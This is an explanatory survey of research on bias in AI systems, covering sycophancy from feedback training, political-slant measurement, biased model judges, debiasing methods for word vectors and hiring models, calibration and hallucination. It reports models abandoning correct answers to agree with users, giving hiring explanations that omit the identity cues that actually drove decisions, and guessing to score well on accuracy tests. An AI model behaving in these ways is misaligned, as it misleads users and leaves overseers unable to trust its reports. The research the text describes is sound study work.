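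These results don't show that training on human approval is harmless. Larger models that had been through feedback training wrote many of the sample answers, so SmolLM3 could have picked up a habit of agreeing from a model that had learned it from raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace whether this happened, and that larger models may behave differently.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. In the first, the user includes a claim with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". In the second, the user objects after the model has answered.

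Yao and colleagues also separated the influence of a user's claim from the model's initial certainty. Suppose a model considers the right answer eight times as likely as a wrong answer, B, and the user's claim quadruples B's likelihood relative to the right answer. The right answer is still twice as likely as B, so the model doesn't change its answer. If a more certain model initially considered the right answer 48 times as likely, the same influence would leave it 12 times as likely. Over many questions, the more certain model would tend to change fewer answers and so look more resistant, even though the claims influenced both models equally.

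Models' deference to claims came from learning to predict text. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of five open models and found this deference in every base model. Base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. The researchers made ten comparisons of this kind for each pair of base and finished models on four sets of questions, and the direction was the same before and after later training in 196 of 200 cases.

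The models' tendency to give in to objections came mostly from later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models gave up at most about 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of certainty. The models with later training gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of. If the user named a wrong alternative, these models switched to it 61–100% of the time, and several did so almost as often when they had been nearly certain of their original answer. Later training also tended to leave models more confident than their accuracy justified.

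The two studies seem to conflict because Yang's base models often gave up correct answers, but Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, which put more pressure on a model than a bare objection. Yao and colleagues also found that no single training stage was responsible for models giving in. Tülu 3 gave in most after supervised fine-tuning and less after feedback training, while OLMo 2 gave in more after each stage.

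### How to measure a political slant

Feedback training could also give a model political leanings if its raters share some. The simplest way to look for them is to give a chatbot a questionnaire designed for people, such as the Political Compass. The think tank Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only xAI's Grok had changed much in response to the shift in American politics.

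Questionnaires can mislead because a chatbot's answer may depend on the wording. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used 72 versions of the question for each political statement and asked each version 30 times. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sampled 300 set-ups per model, in 14 languages, to separate a model's position from the effects of language, phrasing and answer format.

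Training can also teach a model to avoid choosing. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Gemma to 22.1% in the version trained to follow instructions, with similar increases for Llama and Qwen. A more neutral score may therefore show only that a model has learned to decline to answer, and the model could still write a better essay for one side than for the other.

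For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested models for political slant by giving them 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic had trained Claude to show traits such as discussing politics without taking sides. It also tested Claude with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so small differences in the scores mean little.

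OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five on each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as the tested model stating political opinions as its own or amplifying the user's anger. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

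OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in ten was biased.

### Independent tests and users' opinions

Both companies tested their own models against their own standards. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test for the Center for AI Safety in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They asked models to praise and criticise counterparts such as Obama and Reagan, then had GPT-5.5 compare the tone and framing of the answers. Among well-known commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4% for consistency, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%, GPT-5.5 38.0% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity at length but declined to attack Islam as a whole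 and offered a narrower critique.

These scores are much lower than Anthropic's largely because Anthropic compared arguments for and against the same policy, whereas Phan and colleagues often compared different subjects. Two presidents have different records, so fair accounts of them need not match in tone. The scores are good evidence that models treat such subjects differently but weaker evidence that every difference is unfair.

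The results may not carry over to other languages either. *Clash of Languages* (2026) adapted Anthropic's method and found that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the request.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Because Republicans and Democrats largely agreed, partisan suspicion alone cannot explain the result. The perceived slant was four times as strong for OpenAI's models as for Google's.

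### Slant is not the same as error

An answer that users perceive as slanted may still be correct. A model is slanted if it gives only one side's reasons on whether to abolish the death penalty, because that question depends on values. But whether human activity is warming the climate is a factual question, and a model that treats "yes" and "no" as equally good answers is wrong. Hall acknowledges that users may see a true answer as biased or a false one as neutral. Developers who rewarded perceived neutrality on every question could make a model less accurate.

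OpenAI's test partly allows for this, because it penalises one-sided coverage only where there are several legitimate viewpoints, although someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

For factual questions, a better test would count errors separately according to which political side the truth is awkward for. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 facts wrong when the truth is awkward for the left, and 4 of 100 when it is awkward for the right. Its accuracy is politically biased, even if its tone is balanced. None of the measurements above includes this comparison.

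### Whether the political slant comes from raters

Ceron and colleagues looked for the source of political slant in the training data of open models. The pretraining data contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. For OLMo 3, the ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the feedback training data. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished one, though less clearly, so feedback training probably didn't create OLMo 3's slant. Across eight policy areas, the positions in the data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88, but a correlation over so few areas cannot prove that the data caused the slant.

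Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a different conclusion about international disputes. They asked seven pairs of base and chat models which of two countries had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After further training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, but that could easily be chance. Qwen was the only one that ended up strongly favouring China.

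This evidence does not fully support the title of their paper. Later training includes supervised fine-tuning, so the shift may not have come from human raters. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may also have a leaning that a forced choice between two countries does not reveal.

### Models as judges

Language models that stand in for human raters have biases of their own. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models compare pairs of similar answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. An early version of Claude did so in only 24% and usually chose whichever answer came first.

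Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues studied an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compared a model's answers with a fixed set of other answers. The model's win rate was 23% when it was told to be brief and 64% when it was told to be wordy.

In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between products, academic papers and films. In each pair, a person had written one description and a language model had written the other. The models tended to pick the item that a model had described, and did so more often than human judges did. A job applicant who writes without a chatbot could be at a disadvantage if an employer's model has the same preference.

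When a model judges two answers, a developer can remove most of the effect of their order by asking twice, with the answers swapped. The effects of length and style are harder to remove, because a longer answer is sometimes better. If the judge's verdicts serve as the reward, training can amplify the judge's preferences, as it can a human rater's.

Models that agree when grading answers may also share a mistake. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one merely said that the issue was complex, while Claude rated such pairs uneven.

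### Old fault or new one

A reward model, like the loan network, learns by reducing its error on examples of past outcomes. Its examples are the answers that raters chose, while BrainMaker's were the officers a police department had dismissed. Both systems reproduce the judgement of the people who made those decisions, so this kind of bias is older than reward models.

A thumbs-up records a person's opinion of the model's answer, whereas loan repayment doesn't depend on whether the borrower liked the prediction. Collecting more thumbs-up ratings would therefore teach a model more precisely what pleases people, without making it more truthful.

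Sycophancy also has no fixed direction. A network trained on prejudiced loan decisions consistently disfavors the same group, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can agree with a Democrat and then with a Republican. Its opinions could look balanced on average even if it misled both users. An audit that only compares groups of users would miss this, because the chatbot would flatter every group equally.

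## Trials of methods for removing bias

Researchers have tried to remove bias by editing word vectors, changing the training text, adding instructions to prompts and altering the internals of trained models. Most of these methods score well on the measure their designers had in mind and worse on a different one. The most informative trials therefore test a method in a way its designers did not tune it for.

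### Subtracting gender from word vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked with word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. Such vectors can complete analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", but the same steps turned "computer programmer" into "homemaker". The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and found that the differences within the pairs mostly lay along one direction, which they called the gender direction, g.

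They then took every word that has no gender by definition, such as "nurse", and removed the part of its vector, w, that lay along g. Dividing by the length of what was left restored the vector's length to 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

The researchers kept the gender of words such as "queen" but adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

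Suppose that each vector has two numbers and the first measures gender, so that the gender direction g is (1, 0), "she" is (1, 0) and "he" is (−1, 0).

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) |
| engineer | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but the second number still separates the two stereotypically female jobs from the two stereotypically male ones.

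To test the real vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each to ten people. A majority judged 19% of the analogies to be stereotypes before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed. The researchers knew that some bias might remain in how close neutral words were to each other, such as "receptionist" to "softball". Their examples looked better after the edit, but the researchers had no reliable way to measure this kind of bias.

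In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that gender bias could still be detected in word vectors that had been edited to remove it. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words according to the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and used a program to sort the edited vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original gender of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender of 88.88% of them, compared with 98.25% before the edit and 50% for guessing.

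A second method, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2018, did no better. They trained vectors that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could then delete, but Gonen and Goldberg's classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy on these vectors.

The 2016 edit was certain to remove bias as it defined it, because it set the gender projection of every neutral word to exactly zero. Gonen and Goldberg's figures are also limited, because they are based on the most gendered words and some of the groupings have other causes. "Nurse" and "caregiver", for example, would be close together even if equal numbers of men and women did both jobs. But a network that screens CVs could still learn from the edited vectors to prefer stereotypically male words.

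Researchers now commonly check an edit by trying to recover what it removed. Nora Belrose and colleagues devised an edit called LEACE that prevents any linear classifier, one that adds up weighted inputs, from recovering the removed attribute. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was not linear, so such a guarantee would not have covered it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains one new classifier to look for the removed attribute and another to check that the edited representation is still useful.

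### Balancing the training text

If a model copies the frequencies in its training text, developers can try changing them. One method adds a counterfactual copy of each sentence, with the genders swapped. A corpus with 70 sentences that call a nurse "she" and 30 that use "he" becomes one with 100 of each, and the best prediction for "she" falls from 70% to 50%. The method misses cues that the swapping program does not change, such as first names, and it can create false sentences, for example about men giving birth.

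In 2022 Nicholas Meade and two colleagues tested five remedies for bias on several early language models. One remedy was further training on Wikipedia text with the genders swapped. Before this training, BERT preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence about gender about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The training lowered that figure by less than one percentage point. Remedies that improved bias scores often made the models worse at predicting text. This makes the improved scores hard to interpret, because a model that predicts text badly may choose between a stereotype and its opposite almost at random.

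This was a weak test of balancing, since BERT had already learned from the unbalanced text. Rebalancing has worked better where the skew was narrow and known in advance. Perspective's developers made it less sensitive to words such as "gay" by adding harmless comments containing them to its training data, and changing the mix of training faces reversed the race effect in face networks. A chatbot's pretraining text has far more skews than anyone has listed.

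### Instructions not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In 2023, teams led by Alex Tamkin and Akshaj Veldanda found that these instructions worked well against race and gender bias in simple paired-input tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether they also worked in prompts more like those an employer would write.

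In one trial, researchers used 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns. Each prompt included one of four instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fair hiring. In the simple version of the test, race and gender changed the interview rates of four open models by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With the same instructions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring black applicants over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the company was Meta.

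GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same description. Asking for a short explanation before each decision removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, so an employer could not have predicted the effect of one prompt by testing another. Deleting the passages that praised diversity from Meta's description made little difference, which suggests that they did not explain the direction of the bias.

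The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed depending on the applicant's identity, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills from government work would transfer to Meta. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

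Other researchers have since found the same bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of résumés through seven models, using a program that proposed possible biases and tested for them. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with black-sounding names, by about 3 to 5 points. The program discarded any bias that a model often gave as a reason, so the models may have had biases that it did not report. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups in a different hiring task, which suggests that the gaps depend on the set-up as well as the model.

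Instructions have also failed to remove bias outside hiring. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models as agents that made decisions about people. On identical evidence, decisions went against Muslims 9 to 22 percentage points more often, and none of the prompt-based remedies made much difference. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told two models not to penalise grammar or informal language when they graded students' work. Both still did, though the instruction may have reduced the bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) asked models to give reasons for their ratings of anonymised résumés. The effect varied so much between models that the researchers judged the method unreliable.

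A more promising approach takes the final decision away from the model. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu (2026) had models extract the relevant facts from each case, then applied a fixed scoring rule to those facts. This reduced the number of decisions changed by irrelevant details, such as a person's name or an authority's opinion, by a median of 49% across nine models. Basu raised the reduction to 78% by repeatedly revising the extraction prompts wherever problems remained in testing. The 78% figure is a less reliable guide to new cases because the same test was used to guide the revisions and measure the improvement.

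### Editing a model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy resembles the subtraction of gender from word vectors, but it acts inside the model while the model reads. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about black people and over texts about white people, and the difference between the averages gave them a race direction, u, after some rescaling. They found a gender direction in the same way. The edit then moves every representation to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

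v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the projection v · u averages 3 for one group and 7 for the other, the midpoint b is 5. The method sets every applicant's projection to 5, so a projection of 6.5 falls by 1.5. Bolukbasi and colleagues had set the projection to zero. When Karvonen and Marks tried zero, some models still worked, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps in the realistic hiring tests were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. This is better evidence than the early results for word vectors, because the researchers found the two directions using short invented scenarios and then tested the edit on real résumés.

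They also tested the edit on a cue that those scenarios did not use. They replaced the names on the résumés with membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The unedited models favoured applicants from the historically black institutions, and the edit removed most of this advantage. Of the remedies described here, this one has passed the most demanding test, although its designers also created the test.

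Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had earlier developed an edit similar to Karvonen and Marks's, using university admissions. When they applied it to hiring, a Gemma model's bias score fell from 7.28 to 2.67, but the edit did not meaningfully reduce bias in LLaMA 3.2. They concluded that a model's representation of race is specific to the task. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest otherwise, but they used different models and a different way of finding the directions. No independent group appears to have repeated Karvonen and Marks's edit.

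The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a percentage point for two models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic hiring test, the share of applicants Gemma-3 12B accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But raising the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged half of the applicants by 12 points would raise the overall rate by only 6, and doing so for both race and gender would raise it by 12, which is still less than the 13.5-point rise. The edit therefore probably changed something else in the model's judgement. The edit also requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer who rents a commercial chatbot does not have.

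### Prejudice that training suppresses

Chatbot developers rely mostly on supervised fine-tuning and feedback training to prevent prejudiced answers. This training works well against open prejudice but less well against subtler kinds, such as the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found and the biased word associations that Bai and colleagues found in models that passed standard tests.

Part of the reason may be that the training changes how a model uses information about race without removing it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave open models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a black or a white person. The models' approval decisions showed no racial gap, but inside the models the difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer. Artificially strengthening that difference in the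 middle layers could reverse decisions.

A model that reads names will represent some of what they suggest, so finding race inside it is not evidence of unfair treatment. A bank would not amplify that signal on purpose, so the more practical worry is that something else could bring the bias back. Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that another model could rewrite the prompt, without ever asking for discrimination, until the decisions turned against applicants with black-associated names. This is consistent with Karvonen and Marks's tests, where an ordinary company description was enough to produce a gap, although in the opposite direction.

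### Overcorrection

A remedy for bias can also overcorrect. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. The models that had been through later training selected women 13% more often than men with the same qualifications and black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

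Ten of these models had a base version to compare with. Later training raised the advantage for women by 396%, though from a low starting point. The underlying figures imply a rise from just under 3% to just over 13%. The advantage for black candidates rose from about 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to 8%.

Some of this growth may not be specific to race or gender. The base models hardly responded to anything in an application, and later training also raised the weight they gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. The advantages for women and black candidates grew by more than that, but the disability penalty grew by less. The comparison also covers all the later training, so it cannot show how much of the growth came from feedback training.

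The different result for disability may come from the training data. Of the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, an open model, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argued for equality were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. Adding more examples about disability is an obvious remedy to try, but Wang, Shen and Thaler did not test it.

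Whether such a result is an overcorrection depends on the target. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, object that the word "de-biasing" suggests a neutral state independent of anyone's values. If identical applicants should have identical chances, a 13% advantage for women is a bias. Someone who wanted to offset discrimination elsewhere might defend an advantage for black candidates, who receive 32% fewer positive responses from human employers in the experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler cite. But offsetting discrimination could not justify a penalty for disabled candidates, whom human employers also disfavour, and nobody appears to have chosen the size of these advantages.

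A result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed across model generations. The models had to answer a standard prompt with only "yes" or "no", so they might behave differently with a real employer's more detailed prompts.

### Questions on which groups differ

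Equal treatment is sometimes wrong. American law allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates when hiring a director, and it requires an employer that bans headwear to consider an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that has learned to treat every distinction between groups as prejudice will get such questions wrong. Gemini visibly made the same mistake in 2024, when it generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War.

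In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests of fairness for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. They built eight tests of 2,000 questions each, in which the right answer distinguishes between two groups in only half of the questions. Four of the tests concern facts, such as the law or which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as whether a stereotype about one group does more harm than the same statement about another.

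The researchers calculated two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness shows whether the model draws distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

Here A is the number of real differences the model gets right, and F is the number of times it picks a group when there is no difference. Suppose a model gets 600 of the 1,000 real differences right and picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000 questions. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of 0 but could do very well on many of the older tests.

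Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new tests, where guessing would give about 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Newer models may do better.

The researchers then added four published anti-bias instructions to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on the questions about values, where people can reasonably dispute the answers, but it also occurred on questions of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after it was instructed to be fair.

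Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also identified differences where there were none. Wang, Phan and colleagues doubt that a model can learn from any single prompt when a distinction is appropriate. For questions of fact, they suggest letting the model look up the answer in reliable documents instead.

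## Confidence that matches accuracy, and answers withheld

No remedy removes every bias or error, so it helps to know which of a model's answers to doubt. The model could state its confidence in each answer, or decline to answer when its confidence is too low. Both are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

### How to measure calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

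P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

To estimate how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − confidence of bin|

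The table shows 1,000 answers from an invented model.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 percentage points, and the model is overconfident in every bin.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence scores are uninformative. The invented model is right 74.5% of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 74.5%, its calibration error would be zero. Users still could not tell from the scores which answers to doubt.

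### Overconfidence in deep networks

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Guo and colleagues checked whether this was still true of newer designs. They trained LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet, a design from the mid-2010s, on the same small photographs of 100 kinds of object. ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. The gap was smaller on photographs of only ten kinds of object, where the error was 4.6% for ResNet and 3.0% for LeNet.

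Overconfidence grew as Guo and colleagues added layers or made them wider. It also grew with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and with a weaker penalty on large weights. The probable reason, which they did not claim to have proved, is that a large network can learn to classify almost every training example correctly. After that, it can reduce its training loss only by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a right answer from 90% to 99%, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network then shows the same high confidence on new examples, where it is wrong more often.

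They found that temperature scaling, a simple repair, usually worked best. It applies the same formula that language models use to make their word choices more or less random. If a network gives three options probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 68%, 16% and 16%. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on examples held back from training.

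Temperature scaling reduced ResNet's calibration error on the 100 kinds of object from 16.5% to 1.3%. It did not help on a set of news articles where the network was already well calibrated. The method also assumes that the held-back examples resemble those the network will receive in use, so a temperature that works in testing may be wrong in practice if there is dataset bias.

### Language models before and after feedback training

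Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. The models could also estimate the probability that their own answers were true. Models trained to predict whether they would answer a question correctly made useful predictions, but these were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

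Feedback training can undo the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions as 0.7% before reinforcement learning and 7.4% after.

Even a reward for correct answers alone can have this effect. Suppose that for some type of question the answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a model cannot tell which. A calibrated base model gives A a probability of 60%. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, A earns 0.2 more than B on average. With β = 0.05, feedback training then multiplies the odds of A by about 55, as in the example of sycophancy, and the model now gives A a probability of nearly 99%. Always choosing A earns the most reward on average, but A is still right only 60% of the time, so the probability no longer measures the chance of being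 right.

Temperature scaling can repair some of this damage, as Kadavath and colleagues found with their feedback-trained model. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots do not provide. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and treat the share of answers that agree as the model's confidence. In 2025, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found with this method that base models were calibrated, while both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning disrupted that calibration. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that later training tends to leave models overconfident.

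### Why models invent facts

The field calls a plausible but false answer a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even when every sentence in the corpus is true, and that common tests then discourage developers from removing them.

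Their argument about pretraining starts from an easier task, telling valid statements from false ones. A language model can do this task if one treats every statement to which it gives a high enough probability as valid. Its rate of false statements is then linked to its mistakes on the easier task:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The misclassification rate is measured on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration. If nothing in the corpus indicates a person's birthday, the model can recognise the right date no better than chance, so its misclassification rate is about 50%. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is tiny. A calibrated model that states such birthdays will therefore almost always be wrong.

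How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. For birthdays, the full result is

rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

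where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20% and N = 100 million, the rate is at least about 18%, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 points and the formula sets no useful limit. Facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, cause few errors.

If writers mention members of a minority less often, more of the facts about them will appear only once, and a base model should invent more about them. Kalai and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their argument if the facts are equally hard to infer for every group.

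The mathematics relies on a narrow definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it still assumes error-free training text. Real corpora contain falsehoods, which can only add to a model's errors.

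The result also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Its text would not match the frequencies in the corpus, so it would be miscalibrated, but only in the sense that δ measures. Its stated confidence could still be perfectly accurate.

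### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train models to abstain more often, but those models would score lower on most of the tests used to compare them. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses and no chance if it abstains. The tenth test gave partial credit for "I don't know" but might still rate it below an answer that contained some false statements.

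*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). At confidence p, the expected score of a guess is

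p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score of a guess is positive only when the confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
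| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, so that the same model can guess in a quiz but withhold an answer to a medical question.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a check in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results on SimpleQA with no stated penalty, as percentages calculated from the published scores.

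| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check prevented many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high place on an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, the check raised every model's score, whether or not the question stated the penalty. Stating the penalty made the models more careful even without the check. Grok 4's score, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

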